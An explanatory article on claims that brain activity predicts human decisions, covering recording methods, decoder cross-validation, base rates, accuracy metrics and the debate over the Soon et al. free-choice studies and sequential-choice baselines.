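# Predicting human decisions from brain activity, and how to judge such claims

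## What it means to predict a decision from the brain

To predict decisions from brain activity, neuroscientists record signals from a person's brain and try to infer what the person will do next. The decisions are mostly small ones that a laboratory can repeat many times, such as pressing a button with the left or right hand, or taking or refusing a gamble. The physiologist Benjamin Libet prompted much of this work in the early 1980s, when he asked volunteers to move a wrist whenever they liked and to note on a clock when they felt they had decided to. A slow electrical build-up over the brain's motor areas began about 350 milliseconds before the moment the volunteers reported, as Lavazza recounts in *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016).

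People have argued ever since about what this means for free will. Whether such signals allow a forecast is a separate question, which researchers can answer by comparing how often the forecast is right with how often anyone could have guessed correctly without the recording. The forecast comes from a decoder, a statistical model trained to infer a choice, or the moment of acting, from a recording of brain activity.

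### Which option, what moment, how many people

Some forecasts are about which option a person will choose, typically left or right. In one well-known brain-scanning study, for example, a decoder picked the correct hand about 60% of the time, up to seven seconds before people reported deciding.

Other predictions concern when a person will act. Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in twelve people who moved a finger whenever they chose. According to Lavazza, 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region that helps prepare movements, were enough to detect a coming decision to move 700 milliseconds before the person became aware of it, with more than 80% accuracy. Such a prediction can miss a movement or predict one that never comes. It also doesn't specify which finger will move, just as a decoder for left and right may have no information about timing.

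In neuroforecasting, researchers use the average brain responses of a small group to forecast the behaviour of a large population. *NeuroForecasting*, a Stanford interview on this research, gives stock prices and viral videos as examples. Researchers are then forecasting a video's success or a share's price, so the number of cases depends on how many of these outcomes they forecast, not on how many people they scan. If 30 volunteers watch 40 videos in a scanner, the researchers can test 40 forecasts, none of which is about what any single viewer will do.

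### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood. The ratio rises where neurons become more active, because the supply of oxygenated blood there increases. *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience* reports that fMRI covers the whole brain with a precision of a few millimetres. But the signal is slow, peaking roughly four to five seconds after the neural activity that causes it, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. If the relevant neurons fire two seconds before a button press, the signal peaks two or three seconds after the press. Researchers can correct for this delay when they analyse the data later, but a prediction made before the press cannot use the peak.

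Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to track the summed voltage of large populations of cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from one millisecond to the next, as *EEG-Informed fMRI* explains. Because the voltage spreads through tissue and bone before it reaches the scalp, EEG can locate its source only to within centimetres. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same kind of activity produces. It is as fast as EEG and locates the source more precisely.

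Electrodes inside the skull record brain activity with millimetre spatial resolution and millisecond temporal resolution. Surgeons either lay a grid on the surface of the cortex or insert thin depth electrodes, and each contact records the activity of a few cubic millimetres of tissue. Microwires at the tip of a depth electrode can record single neurons, as *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes. However, a patient typically has only 200 to 250 contacts, and *The Human Intracerebral EEG Platform* estimates that depth electrodes sample at most 1% of the brain, so they miss any decision signal elsewhere.

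These recordings come from patients, most of them with epilepsy, because surgeons do not open a healthy volunteer's skull for an experiment. About 30% of the world's 65 million active epilepsy cases are drug-resistant, according to *A Platform for Cognitive Monitoring of Neurosurgical Patients During Hospitalization*. Some of these patients spend a week or more in hospital with electrodes in place while doctors search for the source of their seizures, and researchers may ask them to play a game or press buttons when they feel well enough. Doctors choose where to place the electrodes for medical reasons, so two patients in the same study rarely have the same electrode coverage.

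*Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy* lists small samples and uneven coverage among the main limits of research with implanted electrodes. It also reports that most electrodes turn out to lie in healthy tissue and that researchers remove epileptic activity before the analysis, which partly addresses the worry about diseased brains. But a study may still rest on half a dozen people.

### How a forecast is made

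In a hypothetical experiment, a volunteer wears an EEG cap with 64 electrodes. She presses a left or right button 100 times, 50 with each hand, whenever she likes. The researchers want to know whether they can tell from the EEG, before each press, which hand she will use.

They first cut the continuous recording into trials by finding each press in the log and keeping the two seconds of EEG before it. This is time-locking, which means lining up recordings on an event that has already happened and looking backwards from it.

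Two seconds of signal from 64 electrodes contains far too many numbers for a decoder to learn from only 100 presses, so the researchers choose features, the few numbers per trial that the decoder will receive. Suppose they take the average voltage at each electrode between 700 and 500 milliseconds before the press. Each press is now a list of 64 numbers with a label, left or right. Real studies choose features in many ways. In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, a tutorial based on MEG, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) compressed the data from 160 sensors into about 48 combined signals that kept 99% of the variation. They also averaged trials in groups of four to reduce noise. Averaging helps to show that a signal exists, but a forecast of one press must use a single recording, so accuracy measured on averages does not apply to it.

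Then comes training. Most decoders in this field are linear: they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results,

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄,

where the x's are the 64 voltages, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A score above zero means "right" and a score below zero means "left". A computer searches for the weights that separate the known left presses from the known right ones. With 64 weights and so few presses, it could easily find a combination that fits the accidents of this recording. The usual remedy, as Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) explain in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, is to minimise the sum of two quantities, the error on the training data and a penalty that grows with the size of the weights.

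Researchers then need to test the decoder on held-out data, which they have not used at any step of building it. Varoquaux and colleagues explain that a model could make no mistakes on old data by storing every recording with its label and looking up the answer, yet be useless on new recordings.

Since 100 presses are too few to set many aside permanently, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the presses into ten groups, each with five left and five right. They train a decoder on nine groups, 90 presses, and test how well it predicts the hand used for each press in the remaining group. They repeat this with a new decoder for each group, so that every press is tested once. Suppose the ten decoders predict 6, 7, 5, 6, 8, 6, 5, 7, 6 and 6 presses correctly. The total is 62 out of 100, an accuracy of 62%. The chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing without any information,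 is 50%.

If the presses are independent, the 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about five percentage points, and a 95% range of roughly 52% to 72%. The signal is probably real, but its strength is quite uncertain. Varoquaux and colleagues found that confidence intervals of around 10% were typical when they ran cross-validation on a range of brain-imaging data sets.

Testing a decoder on the same data used to train it can produce absurd results. Grootswagers and colleagues showed 20 volunteers pictures of animate and inanimate objects and trained decoders to tell from the MEG which kind was on the screen. With proper cross-validation, accuracy stayed at chance (50%) until the picture appeared and rose above it about 80 milliseconds later. When they trained and tested on the same data, accuracy was above chance even before the picture appeared.

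### Decoding afterwards and forecasting beforehand

The picture experiment is decoding after the fact, because the recording held the brain's response to an event that had already happened. Much research on choice likewise decodes a choice the person has already made.

The button example is different because the decoder uses only signals from before the press, but its prediction was still made afterward. The researchers knew when the press came, so they could select the right 200 milliseconds of signal. Their 62% accuracy applies only to predicting which hand she will use, given that she will press a button in half a second. A computer following the EEG live would also have to judge at every moment whether a press was coming, and most moments are not followed by one. *Decoding and predicting intentions* (2011), which reports that researchers could decode choices several seconds before a decision,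 still lists live prediction with feedback to the participant as future work.

The two activities also have different aims. Grootswagers and colleagues contrast decoding in neuroscience with brain-computer interfaces, devices that let people operate a computer or robot with their brain signals. Engineers who build these interfaces want the highest accuracy possible in real time. Neuroscientists usually want to learn whether a brain signal contains information about a choice, and for that purpose an accuracy of 57% can be a success if it reliably exceeds 50%. Readers can mistake such a result for a usable forecast.

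### What a complete claim contains

A claim that brain activity predicts a decision cannot be checked until it specifies the outcome, the data, the lead time, the people and situations it covers, and the baseline it beat.

The outcome is what the decoder had to predict, such as the hand, the moment, or a choice that the researchers classed as risky. The data are the signals it received, which a careful report describes precisely. For example, Vanderbilt University's *reward circuit local field potential modulations precede risk taking* (2025) reports that one signal preceding risky bets was stronger rhythmic activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while a playing card was in view. It also matters whether the decoder received anything besides brain signals, such as the odds of the bet.

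Lead time is the interval between the last brain data a forecast uses and the decision or action it predicts. In the button example, the data window runs from 700 to 500 milliseconds before the press, so the lead time is 500 milliseconds. A stated lead time should specify whether it ends at the action or the decision, because the log records the exact time of the press but not of the decision behind it. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* points out that it is often hard to establish when a person decided on a self-initiated action. Data recorded half a second before the press may well come after the decision.

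A decoder that works on new button presses by one volunteer may fail on another person. UT Austin's *Brain Scans Show We Take Risks Because We Can't Stop Ourselves* (2014) describes software that was trained on one set of players of a risk-taking video game and tested on others, whose choices it predicted correctly 71% of the time. That supports a broader claim than a test within one person would, but only about players of this game. The situation tested limits a result just as much. *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* objects that the classic experiments mostly had people raise a left or right hand for no reason and with no consequences, and that it is unclear how far their results extend to decisions people have reasons for.

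The baseline predictor is a simple forecast made without brain data. Suppose our volunteer tends to switch hands, and the rule "the other hand from last time" predicts 60% of her presses correctly. The decoder's 62% is then much less impressive, since its signal may reflect little more than the previous press. To check, the researchers would combine the rule with the EEG in one model and test it on held-out presses. The added value of the brain data is the gain in accuracy over the best baseline predictor. It would be five percentage points if the combined model reached 65%, and zero if it stayed at 60%, no matter how far above chance the decoder scored on its own.

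We can now state the invented result with all five parts. A decoder used EEG that ended 500 milliseconds before each press to predict which hand one volunteer would use. It was correct for 62% of her held-out presses in one session, compared with 60% for a rule based on her previous press.

Few headlines come close to this. UCSF titled a news item *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It's Made* (2026), and Nautilus' *How Your Brain See-Saws between Risk and Reward* (2026) supplies most of the details missing from that title. Six patients with electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex played a video game in which they chose whether to enter hallways lined with bombs and treasure, and their brain activity predicted their choices half a second ahead. The article gives no baseline beyond "better than chance". The players could see the bombs and treasure before they chose, so someone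 watching the screen might also have predicted their choices better than chance, without any brain data.

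## Base rates and what an accuracy figure is worth

When a person chooses between two options, a forecaster can be right more than half the time without any brain recording by always predicting the option that person chooses more often. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, give the example of a person who presses a left button 12 times and a right button 20 times. Predicting "right" every time would be correct for 20 of the 32 presses, or 62.5%. That figure is the base rate of right presses, meaning how often they occur overall. A decoder that scored 62% on this person would beat 50% but do slightly worse than always predicting "right".

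In a well-known scanning study by Soon and colleagues, a decoder picked the correct hand about 60% of the time. The researchers excluded 24 of 36 participants because their presses were too uneven, though a person with 12 left and 20 right presses would have been kept. They then gave the decoder equal numbers of left and right presses, so always predicting one hand would have scored only 50%. In a comment on the study, Lages and Jaworska argue that patterns from one press to the next could still have helped the decoder. They repeated the task with 20 students and no scanner. One student pressed right 28 times out of 32, and another pressed left 31 times out of 32, so predicting "left" every time for the second student would score 97%.

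There is also more than one way to guess. Gerrity, Treuting and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space*, a study of monkeys choosing between objects, describe two kinds of guesser. One always names the commonest option. The other guesses at random but names each option as often as it occurs, and with 12 left and 20 right presses it is correct on average

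0.625² + 0.375² = 53%

of the time. A decoder with 65% accuracy beats the random guesser by 12 percentage points and the constant one by 2.5. The constant guesser is the fairer opponent, because nobody who knows only the base rate can do better.

### Scores that allow for the base rate

One remedy is to score each outcome separately. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* includes a data set in which decoders had to tell from brain signals whether a trial had been an error. Only 20% of the trials were errors, so always answering "no error" would score 80%. One decoder reached 87.4% overall, but it recognised only 57.4% of the errors, against 94.9% of the correct trials.

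These two percentages are the decoder's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of events that the decoder flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

A false negative is an event the decoder missed, and a false positive is a false alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here (57.4 + 94.9) / 2 = 76%. Another decoder in the same comparison recognised 76.6% of the errors and 89.3% of the correct trials. Its balanced accuracy was 83%, so it was clearly better at telling errors from correct trials, even though its ordinary accuracy is slightly lower, at 86.8%.

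Always answering "no error" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Random guessing also gets 50%, whatever the base rate, so Gerrity and colleagues rescale balanced accuracy to make guessing score 0 and perfect prediction score 1. With two options, a balanced accuracy of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

Thölke, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Class imbalance should not throw you off balance*, showed how badly ordinary accuracy can mislead. They drew random numbers from a single distribution, split them into two labelled classes and trained decoders to tell the classes apart, which is impossible. When one class was nine times as common as the other, accuracy rose to 90%, while balanced accuracy stayed at 50%. The same thing happens with real data. In *Forecasting mental states in schizophrenia using digital phenotyping data*,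 which covered ten mental states, accuracy tended to be higher for states with more uneven base rates (a correlation of 0.72), and balanced accuracy tended to be lower (−0.56).

Many decoders produce a probability instead of just "left" or "right", which allows finer scoring. In a simple example, a person presses a button four times, twice with each hand. The decoder gives "right" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 before the two right presses, and 0.6 and 0.3 before the two left presses.

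The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right press received a higher probability than a randomly chosen left press. There are four ways to pair a right press with a left press, and the right press has the higher probability in three of them (0.8 against 0.6, 0.8 against 0.3, and 0.4 against 0.3), so the AUC is 3/4 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold for predicting "right".

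Only the order of the probabilities affects the AUC. As Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the forecasts would then be absurdly low. The Brier score does register such a change. It is the average squared distance between the probability and what happened, counting a right press as 1 and a left press as 0:

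[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.4 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 0)²] / 4 = 0.21

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who states the base rate every time scores base rate × (1 − base rate), which is 0.25 when the base rate is 50% and 0.09 when it is 10%. A score of 0.09 would be very good for predicting left and right presses that are equally common, but worthless for an event that happens one time in ten. The scaled Brier score accounts for this by dividing the score by the base-rate score and subtracting the result from 1. With a 50% base rate, a score of 0.21 becomes 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 0.16.

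Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a decoder gives a 70% probability of "right" before 50 presses and 35 of them are right presses, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 28 are, the true figure is 56% and the decoder is overconfident. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women it had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

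### How well guessing can do by luck

Even when both options are equally common, a guesser rarely scores exactly 50%. The probability of getting at least k of n predictions right by guessing between two such options is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 32 presses, the probability of at least 21 correct guesses is 5.5% and the probability of at least 22 is 2.5%. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if guessing would do at least as well less than 5% of the time, written p < 0.05. A decoder tested on 32 presses therefore needs 22 correct, or 69%. A score of 62.5% would not pass, since about one guesser in nine does that well.

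The requirement falls as the number of trials grows:

| Trials | Correct predictions needed for p < 0.05 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |

In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) complained that many brain-decoding studies compared their accuracy with 50%, ignoring how far a small sample can exceed that by chance. They generated 100 data sets of pure noise, split each into two arbitrary classes and ran three common kinds of decoder with cross-validation. With fewer than 100 samples, some decoders reached 70% accuracy. Changing the number of groups in the cross-validation did not help, and repeating the procedure up to 20 times made almost no difference, because neither adds data. They found much the same with real MEG and intracranial recordings from before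 a stimulus appeared, when there was nothing to decode.

The binomial formula above assumes that each prediction is an independent guess. Cross-validation does not quite meet this assumption, because the decoders share most of their training data and so tend to make related errors. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, tested random data and found that the accuracies did not follow the binomial distribution. They also re-examined 16 patients with disorders of consciousness who had taken part in a brain-computer interface experiment. The result was significant for three patients under the binomial test, but for only one under a permutation test. The choice of test matters greatly for such patients because they may have no other way to show that they are following instructions.

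A permutation test measures how well the same analysis does when there is nothing to predict. Researchers keep the recordings as they are but shuffle the labels, so that a recording from before a left press may now carry the label "right". They train and test the decoder again on the shuffled data, note its accuracy and repeat this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (1 + number of shuffles).

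If the real accuracy beats all of 99 shuffles, p = 1/100.

This procedure also accounts for uneven base rates. A decoder that always predicts "right" for the person with 12 left and 20 right presses will score 62.5% on the real labels and 62.5% after every shuffle, giving p = 1. The procedure can expose mistakes in the analysis too. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), a study of decoding speech from scalp EEG, reran its analysis on labels shuffled within each participant, usually 200 times. The researchers rejected a result if the shuffled data scored significantly above chance on average, because an analysis that succeeds on meaningless labels must be flawed.

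### Accuracy as information

Percentages make weak decoders look better than they are, because guessing already earns 50%. Information theory offers another scale. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, such as which way a fair coin landed. If left and right are equally common and a decoder is correct with probability a for both, each prediction carries

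I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

bits about the choice. At a = 0.5 the result is 0 and at a = 1 it is 1. For 60% accuracy the formula gives

1 + 0.6 × (−0.737) + 0.4 × (−1.322) = 0.03 bits.

An accuracy of 80% gives 0.28 bits per prediction. The 80% decoder is three times as far above chance as the 60% decoder, but its predictions carry almost ten times as much information. About 34 predictions at 60% accuracy carry as much information as one certain answer about a single press.

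The formula does not apply to the earlier example, where the presses were uneven. Always predicting "right" in that example is correct 62.5% of the time but gives no information about any particular press, because the prediction never changes.

### How often a positive forecast is true

Sensitivity is the probability that an event was forecast, given that it occurs. Someone who has received a forecast needs to know the probability that the event will occur, given that forecast. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate.

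Consider a decoder with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for an event that happens on 5% of occasions. In 1,000 occasions there are 50 events, and the decoder flags 40 of them. There are also 950 occasions without the event, and it wrongly flags 20% of those, which is 190. Of its 230 positive forecasts, 40 are true, or about 17%. In general, with b for the base rate,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

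= (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.17.

If the event happened half the time, 80% of the same decoder's positive forecasts would be true. The increase would come entirely from the event being more common. For nine out of ten positive forecasts to be true at the 5% base rate, the decoder would need a specificity of about 99.5% with the same sensitivity.

A positive forecast is still informative, since it raises the probability from 5% to 17%, and a negative forecast lowers it to about 1.3%. But "80% accurate" does not mean that a positive forecast has an 80% chance of being right. The same arithmetic applies to any rare outcome, such as a movement in the next half-second or a rearrest.

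Laboratory studies can hide the problem because researchers often arrange for equal numbers of each outcome, or discard trials until the numbers match. This makes it easier to tell whether a signal exists, but a decoder trained on such data learns probabilities that hold only when the outcomes are equally common. It may give an event an 80% probability when, in ordinary life, the event follows that signal 17% of the time. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) warns that balancing the classes can damage models meant to give reliable risk estimates for individuals. Researchers can correct the probabilities afterwards, but only if they know the base rate where people will use the decoder.

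### Above chance and useful

A significant result means that guessing would rarely do as well. With enough trials, even a tiny advantage over guessing is significant. A decoder that gets 5,100 of 10,000 left-or-right predictions correct has p of about 0.02, although it is right only 51% of the time. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) reports a decoder that chose among ten equally common options, where guessing scores 10%. It identified 22.6% of 1,000 test items, and none of 100,000 shuffles of the labels matched that. The recordings almost certainly contained information about the person's silent speech, but the decoder was still wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

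To analyze a group, researchers often take one accuracy per participant and test whether the average exceeds 50%. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that a significant average shows only that the signal exists in some people. Measured accuracy can fall below 50% by bad luck, but true accuracy cannot, because brain activity cannot carry less than zero information. The true average is therefore above 50% if even a few people have a decodable signal. If a decoder's true accuracy were 70% in five people and 50% in another fifteen, the average would be 55%, although no participant's accuracy would be 55%.

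A failure to beat chance does not prove that the signal is absent. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) compares accuracy tests with a standard statistical test for a difference between two groups' average signals, and finds that accuracy tests can need far more data to detect the same difference. One reason is that accuracy counts only whether each prediction was right, not how close it came. So researchers who want to know whether a brain region carries information about a choice may do better not to use accuracy. But accuracy does matter for a forecast, as do the consequences of its errors.

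The costs of those errors are seldom equal. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend more extensive surgery once the probability of a malignant tumour reaches 10%. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, choosing this threshold amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. They recommend measuring usefulness by net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from correct detections after weighting them by their relative cost. For n patients and a threshold t,

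net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 of the 894 women and wrongly flagged 164, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.44. Giving all the women extensive surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model's advantage was small despite its AUC of 0.91, because at this threshold a missed cancer counts nine times as much as an unnecessary operation. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to show by itself that a model is useful.

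The decoder with 80% sensitivity and specificity can be judged in the same way. Suppose it forecasts risky bets, which a gambler makes on 5% of occasions, and a device steps in whenever the forecast is positive. In 1,000 occasions, the device steps in correctly 40 times and needlessly 190 times. This is better than doing nothing only if the benefit of stopping one risky bet outweighs the harm of 4.75 needless interruptions. If the benefit outweighs the harm of more than 76, the device should step in every time, because that would stop the remaining ten risky bets while adding 760 needless interruptions. A warning tone that barely disturbs the gambler might easily meet the 4.75 threshold, but freezing the account for a day probably would not.

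## Whether brain signals beat a person's previous choices

A base rate ignores the order of choices. Most people switch between two options more often than a coin would, so the previous choice is a simple baseline predictor of the next one. The best-documented dispute in this field is about whether the famous scanning studies of "free" choices found anything that a list of past button presses would not have shown.

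### The scanning studies

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues had volunteers in an fMRI scanner watch a letter that changed every half second. The volunteers pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. By their reports, they made 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before the press. On average, they pressed 21.6 seconds after a trial began.

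These volunteers were a selected group. Soon (2017), in *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, a dissertation on this study and two successors, reports that 36 people took a pretest and 14 of them were scanned. The researchers wanted people who used both hands about equally without being told to, so they required (left − right) / (left + right) to be below 0.30, which allows a split of up to 65 to 35. After the scans they dropped one person who had pressed right too often and another who had chosen "none of these letters" on 24.5% of her presses. That left 12 of the original 36, and at least one of the 24 exclusions was not for uneven presses.

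To find where in the brain the choice could be decoded, the researchers used a method called a searchlight. They divided the brain into voxels, cubes three millimetres wide, and trained a linear decoder on a ball of voxels with a radius of three voxels. Then they moved the ball and trained another decoder, until they had covered the whole scanned volume. They repeated this for 13 time points, from 10 seconds before the press to 16 seconds after it.

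Each volunteer did ten five-minute runs, with about ten presses per run. For each run, the researchers estimated one activity pattern for the left presses and one for the right. They trained each decoder on nine runs and tested it on the remaining run. The decoder therefore classified something close to an average of five presses rather than individual presses.

Activity in two regions predicted the choice with about 60% accuracy, beginning seven seconds before the decision. Because the fMRI signal lags behind brain activity, the activity itself would have begun even earlier. The two regions were the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area around the precuneus, on the inner surface towards the back. In the motor cortex, accuracy reached about 75%, but only after the decision.

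Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the task with a stronger scanner and voxels one millimetre wide. They scanned 12 people and analysed 11, but recorded only from the front of the brain, so they could not check the precuneus. Accuracy first exceeded chance about 7.5 seconds before the decision and reached 57% just before it. The informative region was again in the frontopolar cortex, but in the left hemisphere instead of the right. The study is a partial replication by largely the same research group.

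A third study, published in 2013, replaced the button choice with a mental one. As Soon describes it, volunteers decided spontaneously whether to add or subtract, noted the letter on the screen, and applied the operation to the next two numbers that appeared. They then selected their answer from four numbers in random positions, two of which were wrong for either operation. The finger they used therefore did not depend on the operation, so a decoder could not succeed by detecting preparation for a hand movement. Of 34 people tested, the researchers scanned 22 and analysed data from 17. Accuracy was again about 60%, up to four seconds before the reported decision.

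*The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, a later study from 2023, also decoded intentions from fMRI. Decoding worked when the decoders were trained and tested in the same context, even if people's reasons for choosing differed, but it failed across contexts. The study examined what the brain states behind an intention depend on, so it leaves open whether those states can be used to forecast a choice before people are aware of deciding.

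### The last press as a predictor

Lages and Jaworska repeated the button task without a scanner. They trained a linear decoder of the same type as Soon's on each student's 32 presses, using only the preceding press to predict the next one. The decoder was right 61.6% of the time, significantly above 50%, for the 12 of 20 students who would have passed Soon's test for balanced presses. For all the students except one who pressed left 31 times, the average was 55.4%, which was not significantly above 50% (p = 0.105).

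Individual scores ranged from 28% to 82%. Cross-validation can produce a score as low as 28% when a student has no habit to find. If a student switches exactly half the time, setting aside a few switches for the test leaves more repeats than switches in the training data, so the decoder learns to predict repeats and gets those switches wrong. The 55.4% may therefore be a little too low.

The gap between the two averages may also have a real cause. A person who often switches buttons cannot press one much more than the other, so frequent switchers are more likely to pass a test for balanced presses. Soon's pretest was meant to remove the influence of the base rate, but it may have made the previous press a better predictor among the people he scanned than among people in general.

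Lages and Jaworska ran a second experiment in which 12 people chose between adding and subtracting. It copied a 2007 study in which people held their choice in mind during a delay, and decoders identified that choice with 71% accuracy from one brain region and 61% from another. Predicting each choice from the previous one alone was 64.1% accurate in the 11 people whose choices were balanced enough to analyse.

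Giving a decoder equal numbers of left and right presses does not remove this advantage. If a person switches 64% of the time, then 64% of left presses follow a right and 64% of right presses follow a left, however many of each the researchers keep. Any brain activity left over from the last press would therefore help predict the next. Lages and Jaworska recommended balancing pairs of presses instead, so that left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right occur equally often. They also wrote that their results were not enough to dismiss the brain findings, because they had shown only that previous choices could produce similar scores.

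Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, illustrated the point with ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S):

S A A A S A S A S S

There are five of each, so always guessing the same option would get only half right. But S follows A three times out of five, and A follows S three times out of four. Predicting S after every A and A after every S, and guessing the first choice at random, would get an average of 6.5 out of 10 right, or 65%. The example shows how order can matter in a balanced sequence, but the 65% is not evidence of a habit, because the rules are tested on the same ten choices they came from. Ten flips of a fair coin, scored the same way, would average about 66%. The 61.6% and 64.1% from the experiments avoid this problem because they come from cross-validation.

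The stronger evidence comes from the choices of the people who were scanned. In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the choices from the 2008 and 2013 studies. They predicted each choice from the one before it, picking whichever option had most often followed that previous choice in the person's other runs. This rule was right 64% of the time for left and right, with individual scores from 36% to 75%, and 62% of the time for adding and subtracting, with scores from 48% to 73%. Most people switched more often than they repeated a choice, as did 11 of the 12 who pressed buttons and 14 of the 17 who added or subtracted.

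Even so, Allefeld and colleagues concluded that the choices were close to random. They measured randomness by the entropy rate, the average information each choice gives someone who already knows the previous ones. The rate was about 0.94 bits per choice for the button presses and 0.965 for the arithmetic choices, compared with 1 for a fair coin.

This sounds much less predictable than 64%, but the two figures describe the same habit. For a person who switches with probability s, and whose choices depend only on the last one, the entropy rate is

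H = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂ (1 − s).

The button-pressers switched 64.7% of the time, so knowing the previous press leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the next one. A decoder that predicted about 60% of single presses correctly would leave 0.97 bits. If 0.94 bits means that previous choices hardly matter, then the brain signal matters even less.

Bode and colleagues also tested whether their volunteers' choices were random, and found a departure from randomness in only one of 110 runs. But they noted that the test had limited value with so few presses per run. Each run had about 11 presses, and so ten opportunities to switch. On a test of this kind, a run that short needs roughly nine switches to count as non-random, and a person who switches 64% of the time would reach nine in only about 8% of runs.

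### Machines that guess from history alone

Engineers exploited such habits long before brain scanners existed. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine to play matching pennies, a game in which two players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes Hagelbarger's machine, which he built from relays as a step towards telephone equipment that could adapt to its customers. In Shannon's simpler version, a player moved a lever left or right, and the machine scored a point if it had predicted the move. It searched for patterns in the player's behaviour, stored them and predicted that the player would repeat them, according to a 1953 memo quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023).

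The two machines could also play each other. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software and confirmed the common claim that Shannon's wins despite being simpler. This result doesn't measure how predictable people are.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled a classroom experiment in which students typed "f" or "d" as they pleased while a small program guessed the next key from their earlier choices. The program was right about 70% of the time, mainly because people alternate too much. Pearce's *Aaronson Oracle* is a version that anyone can play online. It takes the last four key presses, finds every earlier time the player entered the same sequence, and predicts whichever key followed more often. Pearce also reports a typical accuracy of around 70%.

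Larger datasets suggest a somewhat lower figure. *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) found that the best achievable average accuracy was closer to 64% when people were told to be random. For a handful of people, no method beat a coin toss. Sequences from people who saw their running wins and losses against a predictor differed little from the rest. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), however, cites earlier research in which people playing a competitive game produced sequences with fewer detectable biases. Its own prediction program used at most the last three choices, to match the limited memory of a human opponent.

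A predictor that isn't tailored to the individual does worse. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) used a lookup table to predict the eighth of eight imaginary coin flips from the first seven. Its mean squared error was 0.2439, compared with 0.25 for always predicting a 50% chance. A forecaster who gave one option a 58% probability every time, and was right 58% of the time, would have about the same error. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) describes 21,975 strings of flips from 167 people for a task of this kind. Because each string is so short, such a table can capture the habits people share but not one person's own.

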